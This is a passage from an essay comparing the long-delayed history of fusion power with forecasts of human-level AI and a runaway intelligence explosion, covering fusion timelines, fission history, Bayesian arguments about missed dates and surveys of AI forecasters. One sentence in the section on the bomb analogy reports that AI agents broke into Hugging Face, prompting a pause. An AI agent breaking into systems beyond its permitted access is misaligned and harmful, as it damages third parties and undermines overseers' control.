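The chart also leaves out the planners' technical assumptions. Path III's date of 1998 was for a "reference" case. Under the same aggressive funding policy, they expected the leading design to produce a demonstration reactor in 1995 if research went well and in 2005 if it went badly. They gave no date for a case in which the physics results were poor, and would have reassessed the design in 1982 if that happened.

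### What caused the delay

The earliest forecasts for fusion power failed because plasma was hard to confine. GAO found that researchers in the 1950s had thought confinement relatively simple and expected a demonstration reactor within ten years. They reached a sufficient density in 1953 and a sufficient temperature in 1962, but never both together for long enough. One early design, the Z-pinch, squeezed the plasma with a magnetic field, but American researchers abandoned it in the early 1970s because they couldn't keep the plasma stable. In 1969 Soviet scientists announced much better confinement in a tokamak, a hollow doughnut-shaped device with a spiralling magnetic field. American laboratories quickly switched to tokamaks, which remain the leading magnetic design.

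More money did not prevent further missed target dates. According to *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, the US magnetic fusion budget grew sixfold after inflation between 1973 and 1977, just as the date for breakeven began to slip. But the research made progress. Dean (2002) calculated that the fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100 million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, came closest to magnetic breakeven in 1997. According to Fumento's (2017) critical history of the field in *State of the Union*, it produced 16 megawatts from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.67.

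Judging by the budget figures, funding almost certainly fell short of the plan. Congress wrote the 1976 timetable into law in 1980, but the government never carried the law out, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The government cancelled a planned successor machine at Princeton in the 1996 budget year, the American Institute of Physics reported, and budget cuts closed the laboratory's main tokamak soon afterwards. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan blames the delay mainly on lack of money and denies that the physics was impossible. He directs a fusion research centre, so he has an interest in that explanation, but the record supports him on the cuts.

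It is much harder to show that the full budget would have produced a power plant. The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, by ERDA's estimate. According to OTA, by 1986 it was paying for the equivalent of about 17,000 person-years of work, compared with 18,000 in Japan and 29,000 in the European Community. The "fusion never" chart therefore can't explain why nobody else built a reactor.

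Engineering accounts for less of the early delay, because researchers were still working on the plasma itself, but it could matter far more from now on. ERDA's planners thought a demonstration reactor would require work in 21 areas, 17 of which were mainly engineering, including superconducting magnets, tritium handling and materials. The most expensive supporting facility they wanted was a $500 million reactor for testing materials and components. Nobody has yet built a machine that exposes materials to a power plant's dose of fusion neutrons, and no fusion device has bred the tritium it burns.

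The evidence of engineering delay is clearer at ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France. In 2022 its builders had to repair cracked cooling pipes and large sections of the reactor vessel that didn't fit together accurately enough. ITER also shows that generous funding doesn't guarantee speed, since by 2017 its estimated cost had grown fourfold to €20 billion.

Cheaper energy sources have so far delayed fusion mostly by making people less willing to pay for it. Paz-Soldan notes that fusion budgets roughly followed the price of oil, sometimes with a lag. They surged after the 1973 embargo and collapsed in the 1980s. The Department of Energy rewrote its programme to fit "the present conditions of the energy situation" (DOE, 1985). Fumento argues that fusion has never met an urgent need, because coal, gas and ordinary nuclear plants already supplied electricity.

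No fusion plant has yet been ready to compete on price. In 1986 the department's advisory board, ERAB (1986), thought it unrealistic even to compare costs at such an early stage. Even if the physics and engineering succeed, fusion power could still be too expensive to sell. Fumento reports that Robert Hirsch, the official who began the work on the 1976 plan, wrote in 2015 that tokamak power "will almost certainly be a commercial failure", though he still had hopes for other designs.

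### Where fusion stands in 2026

The National Ignition Facility in California was the first laboratory to pass scientific breakeven. Its scientists had aimed for ignition, a self-sustaining burn in the fuel, by 2010 and then by 2012. In 2016 the Department of Energy doubted whether the facility could ever achieve it in its existing form. On 5 December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a peppercorn-sized target, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, a Q of about 1.5. In April 2025 the facility obtained 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a Q of about 4.

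These results are far from gain for a whole plant. The lasers take about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the 2025 shot returned less than 3 percent of the energy used. If a plant turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity, it would need a Q of about 360 just to power these lasers. With lasers that delivered 10 percent of their electricity to the target, a Q of about 24 would be enough. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, while the National Ignition Facility fires roughly once a day. Its builders designed it largely for nuclear weapons research and never intended it to generate electricity.

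ITER's designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a tenfold gain (Q = 10), for several minutes at a time. They originally planned to produce first plasma in 2020 and reach full fusion in 2023. By 2017 those dates were 2025 and 2035. In 2024 the ITER Organization announced another schedule, with research operations starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039, 16 years after the original date for full fusion. ITER will not generate electricity, so a demonstration power plant would have to follow it.

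Private companies promise much earlier dates. They had raised a total of about $7 billion by 2024, according to a chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces. The aerospace company Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that it would build a test reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within another five. As Fumento notes, the company published no data to support this, and that period has now passed without a working reactor.

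Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded by MIT researchers, has a stronger technical record. In 2021 it tested a large superconducting magnet at 20 tesla, strong enough for a tokamak much smaller than ITER. At the time it planned to reach a Q above 1 in 2025 with its SPARC tokamak. By 2025 it had moved that goal to 2027, with a power plant in Virginia to follow in the early 2030s.

Helion, a company in Washington state, plans to recover electricity directly from the changing magnetic field around its plasma, without a steam turbine. In 2021 it promised to demonstrate net electricity in 2024 with its seventh machine, Polaris, but Polaris only began operating around the end of that year. Helion has also agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant starting in 2028, which is much more demanding than achieving a Q above 1 because it requires a working commercial plant.

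Governments have shortened their timetables too. In April 2022 the White House announced a "bold decadal vision" to speed up commercial fusion. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) called such official claims so exaggerated that they raised doubts about the government's scientific competence. Paz-Soldan also speaks of a "decadal timescale", but he means a credible path to pilot plants within about ten years if investment and technical progress continue. He explicitly does not promise fusion power by then.

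## Whether artificial intelligence resembles fusion power

People who compare a singularity with fusion power seldom spell out the argument. In full, it goes something like this:

1. Fusion power was possible in principle, experts promised it, and governments paid for research on it.
2. Some seventy years later, it still hasn't arrived.
3. A singularity also looks possible in principle, experts promise it, and companies are paying for the research.
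4. So its promise deserves little trust.

The conclusion follows only if projects that are possible, promised and funded usually disappoint. The Apollo programme was all three, and astronauts walked on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Fusion had less money than the argument suggests. *Your Book Review*, a review of *The Future of Fusion Energy*, says it was clear by the 1970s that fusion power was possible but very hard. The review puts the total cost of developing it below that of Apollo, but American budgets were far smaller than even the slower paths in the 1976 plan required.

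Fusion shows that a possible, promised and partly funded technology can be many decades late. That is a good reason to distrust 2045 or any other date for a singularity, but a much weaker reason to think one will never occur, because nobody has shown that fusion power will never come. The National Ignition Facility passed scientific breakeven in 2022, six years after the US government doubted that it could ignite its fuel at all.

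In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) drew on sixty years of experience in plasma physics to describe the delay. When the research programmes were ten years old, a reactor was forecast to be ten years away. After twenty years, it was forecast to be twenty years away, and by 2022 a commercially viable reactor could be more than fifty years away. The date keeps moving, but each forecast still includes one. A sceptic can conclude "never" from this pattern only by assuming that it will continue forever, which is the point in dispute.

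### Zoellner's three premises

Most people who use the comparison say that AI is like fusion. On 11 November 2021 Logan Zoellner argued on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people write about AI, that AI was in a worse position. Zoellner (2021), in *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, compared fusion with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same as human-level AI. He gave three reasons to expect fusion first:

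1. *Known laws.* Scientists fully understand the physics behind fusion. They don't agree on the rules that determine how an AGI would work, or whether it would.
2. *An agreed blueprint.* Fusion has a design that scientists universally expect to work. In AI, the general view was that existing designs would fail however far developers scaled them up.
3. *Money.* A worldwide consortium had tens of billions of dollars to build its fusion machine. The largest AI projects cost tens of millions, and people often called them too expensive.

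Zoellner concluded that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion, and probably much further away. This conclusion compares when the two technologies are likely to arrive, but leaves open whether AGI ever will. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading the forum, lists the post with a score of zero and eight comments.

He also gave fusion less than an even chance of achieving "positive energy" by 2035, then ITER's target date. ITER has since moved its deuterium-tritium experiments to 2039, so he was right to doubt that schedule. But if "positive energy" means that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it, the National Ignition Facility achieved it thirteen months after he wrote. If it means generating more electricity than the whole plant uses, his forecast is still unresolved.

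One commenter thought that the argument rested entirely on funding, which depends on what politicians and the public think and so reveals little about the technology. The commenter also thought that Zoellner should have compared ITER's construction cost, which covers many years and many teams, with everything that AI researchers spend on chips over a similar period, rather than with the cost of training a single model.

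The same commenter denied that scientists agree that tokamaks can produce practically useful energy. Zoellner answered that about 99 percent of people who had studied fusion would expect a tokamak to reach a Q above 1 with current technology. Both could be right, because a Q just above 1 is far below what a power plant needs.

Another commenter doubted that Zoellner's three conditions predict much, because a technology that engineers know how to build may never be built, while a less predictable one succeeds. In the 1930s Hitler planned a railway to connect many European cities, with tracks 3 metres apart, about twice the standard width. It needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it. Moon landings and smartphones were less predictable, but people did land on the Moon and now carry smartphones.

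### The premises in 2026

The first premise is still true, but it matters less than Zoellner thought. Physicists in the 1950s knew the laws of fusion and still badly underestimated how hard it would be to confine a plasma, while developers have built capable language models without a theory of intelligence. Known laws do help engineers estimate what a design change will achieve. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, Heninger (2025) gives the example of a superconducting tape developed in 2018, which allows magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, so that a reactor needs only an eighth of the volume. AI researchers can extend past trends, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether the next system will speed up research enough to start a runaway. The lack of a theory is therefore a reason to be very uncertain about dates, in both directions.

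The blueprint for AI looks much better than it did in 2021. Developers scaled up language models, added training by trial and error, and by 2026 had agents that could do some research tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether these methods can reach human-level AI, but the methods have gone much further than the second premise implies.

That premise also made fusion look too easy, because the agreed blueprint was for an experiment. Heninger, who worked in fusion before he turned to AI policy, accepts that nobody has tested a tokamak at the scale of a power plant. A critic of official fusion claims went further in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, writing that even if ITER reaches its planned gain, it will not match what the first fission reactor proved in 1942. The critic thought proof of principle would probably take another machine or an upgrade of ITER.

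AI companies now spend more in a year than fusion researchers received in decades. Nearly seventy years of fusion research worldwide had cost "many tens of billions of dollars", according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center that seems to predate the 2022 breakeven. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for that year alone, though some of that is for purposes other than AI.

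If better funding means earlier arrival, Zoellner's third premise now favours AI. The commenter's objection still applies, because the funding reflects what investors believe and they may be wrong. The change in funding affects the wider analogy more, because to the extent that fusion was late for lack of money, its delay is poor evidence about a well-funded field.

### Fusion power and the runaway

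Fusion power is better compared with runaway AI self-improvement than with AI in general. Useful AI isn't a singularity, so the fact that AI has arrived and fusion hasn't is not enough to dismiss the analogy. Several people who doubt a singularity still expect advanced AI. Walsh expects superhuman machines without an explosion. The blog post *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) likens AI forecasts to those for fusion and Mars travel. It accepts that AGI will eventually come but expects design constraints to limit any runaway. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher who has written on risks to humanity's survival, thinks that transformative AI is probably a decade away but that AI self-improvement might not work at all.

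| | Fusion power | Useful AI | A runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the goal | laws known, plant-scale plasma untested | no agreed theory of intelligence | simple growth models, but r uncertain |
| Value of partial success | scientific results, no electricity to sell | high | none as a runaway, though the AI is still useful |
| Revenue before completion | very little | already large | comes from useful AI |
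| Speed of experiments | years for a large machine | hours to months | the same for software, years for chip factories |
| Funding | tens of billions of dollars over decades | hundreds of billions a year | shared with useful AI |
| Finishing line | electricity at a competitive price | disputed | doubling times that keep shrinking without extra staff or chips |

Fusion power and a runaway both require passing a threshold, which is a Q well above 1 for a power plant and an r above 1 for a closed research loop. Fusion researchers made great progress below their threshold and still had no electricity to sell. AI could likewise become very capable without ever running away.

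But fusion researchers can estimate the Q a plant needs and measure how close they are. Nobody knows the current value of r that well, so the remaining gap could be large, or there could be none once AI does nearly all the research. We can't tell which is true from how long fusion has taken.

Companies can also sell AI that falls short of their goal. A coding agent that completes half of its tasks may be worth paying for, but a reactor with half the gain it needs has no electricity to sell. Fusion companies do have a little else to sell. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies its superconducting tape to other fusion start-ups, and Heninger reports an unconfirmed rumour that it charges no more than the tape costs to make, in return for shares in those companies. Revenue from imperfect AI makes developers less dependent on patient governments than fusion researchers were. It can't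 remove diminishing returns, but it lets developers keep trying for longer.

Demand for the two technologies also differs. One commenter on Heninger's essay pointed out that fusion would mainly replace other sources of electricity, whereas AI could change almost any kind of intellectual work. Heninger replied that very cheap fusion could also transform the economy, as cheap energy did in the Industrial Revolution, but he didn't think anyone could promise such prices yet. Until fusion is that cheap, it has to compete with existing power stations, while AI competes largely with expensive human labour.

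Another commenter pointed out that AI systems are likely to play a growing part in making the next AI systems, while fusion has no such loop, because the energy for designing and building the next reactor can come from any source. This is the difference that matters most for a runaway. The history of fusion therefore doesn't test the mechanism that Good described, though Intel's chip-design loop comes closer to doing so.

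The essay *how do you build the everything machine?* accepts that fusion and AGI have both earned the joke about always being twenty years away, but finds fusion more credible. We know that fusion happens in stars and why it is hard to reproduce on Earth, whereas computer scientists disagree about what AGI is. A company can therefore announce AGI early, and a sceptic can refuse forever to recognise it. The definition matters less for a runaway, which would show in doubling times whatever people called the machines.

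### The bomb and the reactor

A commenter on Zoellner's post objected that fusion had been easy for about seventy years. The United States first tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before Bhabha's forecast in Geneva, and only *controlled* fusion proved hard. The commenter thought AGI was more like the bomb because it would sustain itself once somebody achieved it.

Most of the requirements that have delayed fusion power plants don't apply to a fusion bomb, which doesn't have to confine a plasma for long, breed tritium, survive its own neutrons or make a profit. People would need control to get the benefits they hope for from a singularity, but a disaster could happen without it. If a runaway in AI is like a bomb in this way, the long wait for fusion power is no reason to think the runaway is far off.

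The reply, however, depends on the assumption that a human-level machine would set off a self-sustaining process. Even uncontrolled fusion was easy only because its designers already had a trigger, the fission bomb, which compressed and heated the fuel in an instant. The Bulletin's critic describes the target at the National Ignition Facility as in effect a miniature version of a hydrogen bomb's fusion stage, with lasers in place of the fission bomb. That version did not pass breakeven until 2022. For an intelligence explosion, the trigger would be AI that can take over AI research, and the fuel would be the improvements still to be found. If each improvement takes too much effort, the process fades after the trigger goes off.

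Commercial developers also can't ignore control the way the comparison suggests, because customers won't pay for a system that does things they haven't asked for. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, is a small example of how loss of control can slow development. A company or government that cared only about winning a race might not pause.

The same commenter also argued the other side: self-sustaining fusion arises spontaneously in nature, as in stars, while nobody has ever observed AGI there, or any intelligence beyond this planet. Human brains largely answer this objection for human-level AI, because they show that physical systems can have general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence for runaway growth in intelligence. As the 2019 blog post notes, nature contains no example of intelligence orders of magnitude above ours. It also contains no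 example of a mind that redesigns itself at an accelerating rate.

### Fission and the nine years after "moonshine"

Nuclear fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, had almost the opposite history to fusion. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from transforming atoms as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was in London when he read a summary of the speech. He had no job or laboratory, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article describes him living in a hotel on about a year's savings and reading scientific papers.

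Szilard's answer was the chain reaction. Popular accounts say he had the idea the day after the speech while crossing a London street, though he dated it to October in a recollection quoted by the Atomic Archive. He imagined an element that gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. Those two neutrons would set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions in a single round, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

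This process also has a threshold. If each reaction causes 0.9 further reactions on average, one starting reaction leads to only ten in total and the chain dies out. If each reaction causes more than one on average, the chain grows exponentially until something stops it. The threshold resembles r = 1 in the research loop, although a loop with a constant r above 1 would grow faster than exponentially.

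Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934, but the Nuclear Museum notes that neither he nor anyone else knew which element would work. Chemists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938. On 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining, controlled chain reaction in a squash court under a Chicago sports stand. In *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, Wattenberg (1993) stresses how carefully Fermi worked, deciding on every step and measurement himself.

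The computer scientist Stuart Russell used this story to argue against colleagues who thought superhuman AI was centuries away. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he observed that the decisive idea can come within hours of an expert's denial, though he accepted that this proves nothing about AI.

Rutherford's mistake counts against "never" because he was right only about the methods he knew. Those methods fired protons at atoms and used far more energy than they released. Szilard's method used neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before, and let each reaction start the next. A known obstacle rules out only known methods, so anyone who says a runaway will never happen has to rule out unknown ones too.

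Fission is no better than fusion as a guide to dates. People remember Szilard's patent because it worked, but plenty of other confident inventors' patents led nowhere. Fission and fusion also belong to the same science and attracted some of the same physicists, yet fission took nine years and fusion has taken more than seventy. They differ in a physical detail, which is that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus at room temperature, while fusion fuel has to be extremely hot. The corresponding details for AI are the returns to research and the bottlenecks around it, and the history of fission and fusion provides no evidence about either.

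### Why the choice of examples decides the answer

Walsh quotes Pinker's list of five things that never arrived, which includes domed cities and jet-pack commuting. An optimist can reply with things that did arrive, such as powered flight, nuclear fission and electric rocket engines. Turchi recalls that people used to joke that electric propulsion, like fusion, was always thirty years away, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. People stop telling this joke about a technology once it is in use, so anyone who collects such jokes will mostly find technologies that have not yet arrived.

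Fusion power, Hitler's railway and Pinker's five examples have not arrived, while flight, fission, electric propulsion, the Moon landing and the smartphone have. That is a success rate of 5 in 12, or 42 percent, but the figure depends only on how many examples each side happened to think of.

Readers of the 2019 blog post had the same dispute. One claimed that most technologies forecast for twenty or thirty years ahead had appeared. The author replied that people easily remember the forecasts that came true and forget the failed ones, such as flying cars, moonbases and space colonies. To settle the dispute, someone would have to list every technology that experts forecast in a given year, before checking the outcomes, and then count how many appeared. Even that would give only a starting estimate for AI, which could differ from the average technology in ways that matter.

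The failures also had different causes. Jet packs exist but are impractical for commuting, and few people would pay what a domed city costs. The broad railway lost its sponsor when Germany lost the war. None of these cases bears much on AI, because companies want more capable systems and are paying for them. Fusion is a fairer comparison than anything on Pinker's list, because governments wanted it and difficult physics and engineering still held it back.

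Turchi suggests that electric propulsion succeeded before fusion because engineers could build, test and revise devices quickly, while useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that. AI software research looks more like electric propulsion, because developers can run many small experiments in days, even though the largest training runs take much longer. But if each round of improvement eventually needs new chip factories and power stations, progress will depend on construction projects that take years, and fusion will be the better comparison.

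## What decades of missed forecasts show

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, predicted in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012) that the singularity is "10 years away ... and always will be". He also described speaking at an October 2011 conference in New York for people who expect Kurzweil's singularity, where he had to start early because another speaker couldn't get a small swarm of robots to work.

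AI forecasters have missed enough dates to deserve the jokes about them. But predicted dates can slip for several reasons, and only some of those are grounds for doubting that the event will ever happen.

### Three ways for a date to recede

When someone repeatedly predicts a year, misses, and picks a later one by the same method, the misses discredit the method. If a forecaster expects human-level AI once computers reach a certain speed, and computers reach that speed without producing it, the next date based on speed deserves little trust. The misses are much weaker evidence that the event will never happen. US officials kept pushing back the date for scientific breakeven in fusion, for example, but a laboratory passed breakeven in 2022.

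A predicted date can also keep moving back without anyone making a mistake. Suppose an event has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, no matter how long it has already failed to happen. The expected wait is 1/0.04, or 25 years, and after ten years without the event it is still 25 years. An atom of promethium-145, a radioactive metal, decays almost exactly this way. A forecaster who gives the expected wait as 25 years every year is correct each time, yet the event has a 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64 percent, chance of happening within 25 years, and about a 50 percent chance of happening within 17.

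Fusion seems to follow a third pattern, in which the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. Turchi described it as a problem where "the only time scale is the elapsed time". In one formula with this property, the chance of waiting at least another *s* years after *t* years without success is t/(t + s). After 70 years, there is an even chance of waiting at least 70 more, and the chance of success in the next year is only 1.4 percent. This pattern is reasonable when people learn from each failure that the problem is harder than they thought.

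| Years already spent | Chance of success within 25 more years, at a constant 4% a year | The same chance if the median wait equals the time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 71% |
| 30 | 64% | 45% |
| 70 | 64% | 26% |

Even the right-hand column doesn't imply that success will never come. After 70 years, the formula still gives a 90 percent chance of success within the next 630 years. Turchi suspects that the pattern occurs in a technology's early, exploratory stage, when forecasters have more enthusiasm than facts. Quick, repeated experiments, like those on electric propulsion, can end this stage.

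### How much seventy years of waiting should count

A sceptic can argue for "never" more carefully with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The sceptic might start with a 20 percent chance that the event is impossible and an 80 percent chance that it is possible, in which case it has a 4 percent chance of happening each year. The new evidence is that 70 years have passed without it.

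Seventy years without the event are certain if it is impossible, and have a probability of 0.96⁷⁰, or about 5.7 percent, if it is possible. Multiplying each figure by its starting probability gives 0.20 for "never" and 0.8 × 0.057, or about 0.046, for "possible but late". The probability of "never" has therefore risen from 20 percent to 0.20 / 0.246, or about 81 percent.

The calculation is sound, and it explains why a long wait makes people doubtful. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

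| Starting assumptions | Probability of "never" after 70 years |
|---|---|
| 20% "never", otherwise 4% a year | 81% |
| 5% "never", otherwise 4% a year | 48% |
| 20% "never", otherwise 1% a year | 34% |
| 20% "never", otherwise 4% a year, but only in the last ten years | 27% |

The last row matters most for AI. Researchers in the 1950s had almost no chance of building human-level AI on the computers they had, so their failure is little evidence about whether later researchers will succeed, and those years should hardly count as attempts.

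The assumption of a constant chance also fails when a project makes visible progress. Suppose a project needs five discoveries, one after another, and researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of making the next one, so the expected wait at the start is 50 years. After 50 years without a finished product, an observer who only counts years will be discouraged. But the expected wait is now ten years if researchers have made four of the discoveries, and still 50 if they have made none. The observer has to look at the intermediate results to tell the difference. For AI, nobody knows the full list of discoveries needed, so people can see progress without knowing how much remains.

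The yearly chance could also fall. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, describes 2028 to 2032 as a make-or-break period. Until then, the AI industry can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. By 2032, at current rates, it will be using such a large share of them that further growth will have to wait for new factories. On this view, human-level AI is unusually likely in the next few years, and if it doesn't arrive then, progress will slow.

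A runaway can't begin until AI does nearly all of the research. That hasn't happened in the 70 years since AI research began, so the absence of a runaway so far is hardly evidence against one.

### The record since 1950

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. He expected machines to fool judges about 30 percent of the time by the year 2000. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. By 1985 no machine came close. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000, but nobody had built one by then.

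When Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he knew that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed it out. He therefore named fixed years, 2005 and 2030, to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity", since the deadline in "within thirty years" can move later each time someone repeats the phrase. He expected computing power to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, but it has kept growing.

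Kurzweil has also kept his forecasts fixed for about two decades. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. Both dates may turn out to be wrong, but they haven't receded, so Shermer's joke doesn't describe them.

Famous examples can't show how forecasters do in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median expert when the source was a survey. The results were poor for experts:

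- Their dates varied so much that gaps of fifty years were common.
- Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Among non-experts it was 13 of 33 (39 percent).
- Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the waits they had forecast looked much like those in all the others.

Armstrong and Sotala think people should have expected these forecasts to miss. Experts become reliable when they get quick feedback, and nobody has had any on when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", a large amount of known work, from insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters assumed AI would follow once computers matched some property of the brain, without showing that no new insights were needed.

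This is good evidence against trusting any single expert's date. It is weaker evidence that experts always place AI twenty years away, since about two thirds of them chose some other distance. The resemblance between failed and recent predictions is also weaker evidence against the recent ones than it seems, because a correct forecast made twenty years before the event would look just like a failed one until the event happened. Reducing a forecast to a single year also loses information. Armstrong's rule turns Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so his forecast would count as failed while the window is still open.

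Shermer also complained that prophets tend to place the great event within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly had proposed the same pattern as a "law" in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the pattern does not seem to hold for AI forecasters as a group.

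AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* re-examines the same collection. Its researchers removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, and added some predictions, which left 65. They found almost no relation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for human-level AI (a correlation of −0.017). Predictions from before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away, but most of them were made within twenty years of each other, so the similarity isn't surprising. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time.

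AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. People who expect an early date are more likely to announce it, so the best-known forecasts, including Simon's, probably gave earlier dates than most researchers of the time expected.

### Where sceptics and experts were too slow

Sceptics have a forecasting record too. In an essay on mistaken predictions, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) wrote that no AI program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He argued that this showed how far AI was from improving itself. Less than a decade later, AI agents were writing most of the new code at Anthropic. Brooks was describing 2017 and did not say when this would change, but he thought AGI was "far, far further away" than many pundits claimed.

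Brooks based his essay partly on Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His best example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to guide bombs and nearly cancelled the programme several times. GPS later became essential to aircraft and electricity grids, and people used it to track their running. Brooks thought that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and again in 2017, and that they were probably underestimating its long-run effect. The law is hard to test because it doesn't define how long the short run lasts.

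Shermer's serious forecast was that AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence. Nobody can check that yet. His main reason was that scientists couldn't explain how even a roundworm thinks, which is a much weaker reason now because developers have since built language models without explaining any brain.

The best evidence of underestimation comes from checking old forecasts against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares predictions that 169 people made in 2022 with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Some of the forecasters were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Both also overestimated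 progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about everything.

The same thing happened with newer questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey about a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent by solving five of just 15 problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one, so the field as a whole had advanced less than the new score suggests.

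In the spring of 2026 the institute asked experts to forecast METR's time horizon, this time defined as the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

People with a strong interest in AI did better at forecasting 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks but too high on how much the public would care about AI. They also underestimated revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30 billion.

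In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so short-range accuracy doesn't tell us whose long-range dates to believe. The two groups agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores imply. Sceptics who underestimate benchmark scores may still be right that a system with excellent scores can't do a researcher's job.

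### The dates in late 2026

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier, rather than one year later as it would if the technology always seemed equally far away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, it collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Together they gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. A smaller survey in 2022 had put that date at 2060.

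The wording of the question changed the forecast even more than the passing year did. Respondents gave 2116 as the date by which there was a 50 percent chance that all human occupations could be fully automated. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so this answer is inconsistent with the forecast for such machines. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents were giving a rough impression instead of calculating.

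The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

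Because of the 80 percent condition, the point where AGI becomes more likely than not comes later than such a date, though news reports often treat the two as the same. The experts also gave a 75 percent chance by 2065 on the same condition, and combining these figures puts the overall 50 percent mark in the late 2050s. The question is also indirect, because the experts had to predict what a panel will agree on. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error involving another question of this kind.

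Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus, where the predicted dates are much earlier. To count as "general AI" there, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, among other requirements. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds this definition too strict because it requires skill with robots, which a system wouldn't need to do research, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The site also seems to attract people unusually interested in AI.

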